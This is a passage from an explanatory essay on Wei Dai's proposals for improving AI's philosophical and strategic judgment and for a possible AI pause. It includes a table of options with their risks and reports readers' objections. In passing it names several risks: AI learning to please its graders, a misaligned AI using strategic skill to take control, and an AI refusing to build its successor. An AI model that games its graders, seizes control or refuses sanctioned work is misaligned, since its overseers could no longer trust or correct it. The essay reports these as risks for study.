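| Solving metaphilosophy | Time for a serious attempt | A small chance of an early breakthrough | People can't tell whether a theory is right |
| Making problems legible | Reasons not to end the pause too soon | More caution, and better questions for AI advisers | Leaders understand the problem and go ahead anyway |
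| Training and testing AI in philosophy | Better AI when development resumes | Somewhat better advice on early decisions | AI learns to please its graders |
| Improving AI's strategic judgment | Help with planning what comes next | Advice on the whole transition, possibly including a late pause | A misaligned AI gets better at taking control |
| Alignment | Safer AI when development resumes | Protection against a takeover | An earlier release while philosophical problems remain |

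Training and testing AI in philosophy is probably the easiest philosophical option to fund quickly. If experts were paid $100 an hour, a million ten-minute ratings of arguments would cost about $17 million. A foundation could pay for a smaller set and learn within a year whether models trained on it judged unfamiliar arguments better. One critic doubted that philosophy needs separate treatment and would instead work on the general problem of rewarding honest and competent behavior. That work might also help with philosophy, but developers would still need to know which philosophical answers to reward.

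If AI development is not paused, Dai's own preference is somewhat different. When someone asked him in 2026 how he would use $1 billion worth of AI labor in the last period before superintelligence, he said that it depended on what the AI was like, but that good strategic advice might be even more important than philosophical competence. He had in mind advice about the largest choices, such as whether to build the next system at all, because he thought companies would probably train AI to complete concrete tasks anyway. He would start by asking the AI which questions to ask it.

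Strategic judgment, like philosophy, lacks feedback, but Dai argues in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (Dai 2026) that it may be easier to teach because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and AI can start with smaller plans whose results are visible. For example, a company can see within months whether a product plan worked, though success with such plans may not carry over to a decision nobody has faced before.

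Dai hopes such an AI would recognize its own weaknesses and help people arrange a pause. He doesn't want it to simply refuse to build its successor, because he considers that a form of misalignment that companies could easily train away. The plan depends on the AI being aligned, because a misaligned one could use the same skill to take over.

Some readers thought the problem wasn't a lack of good judgment. One observed that plenty of humans already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the power to coordinate the world. Another worried that companies would train AI until it stopped assessing the risks accurately.

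A third reader expected AI's strategic ability to improve along with its general capabilities, but thought that making its advice trusted would take deliberate work on auditing and institutions. Dai also saw trust as a problem, since leaders might not think to ask an AI strategic questions or might not believe its answers. If strategic ability will improve anyway, an extra researcher would probably do more good by finding ways for rival governments and companies to check an AI's advice than by improving the advice.
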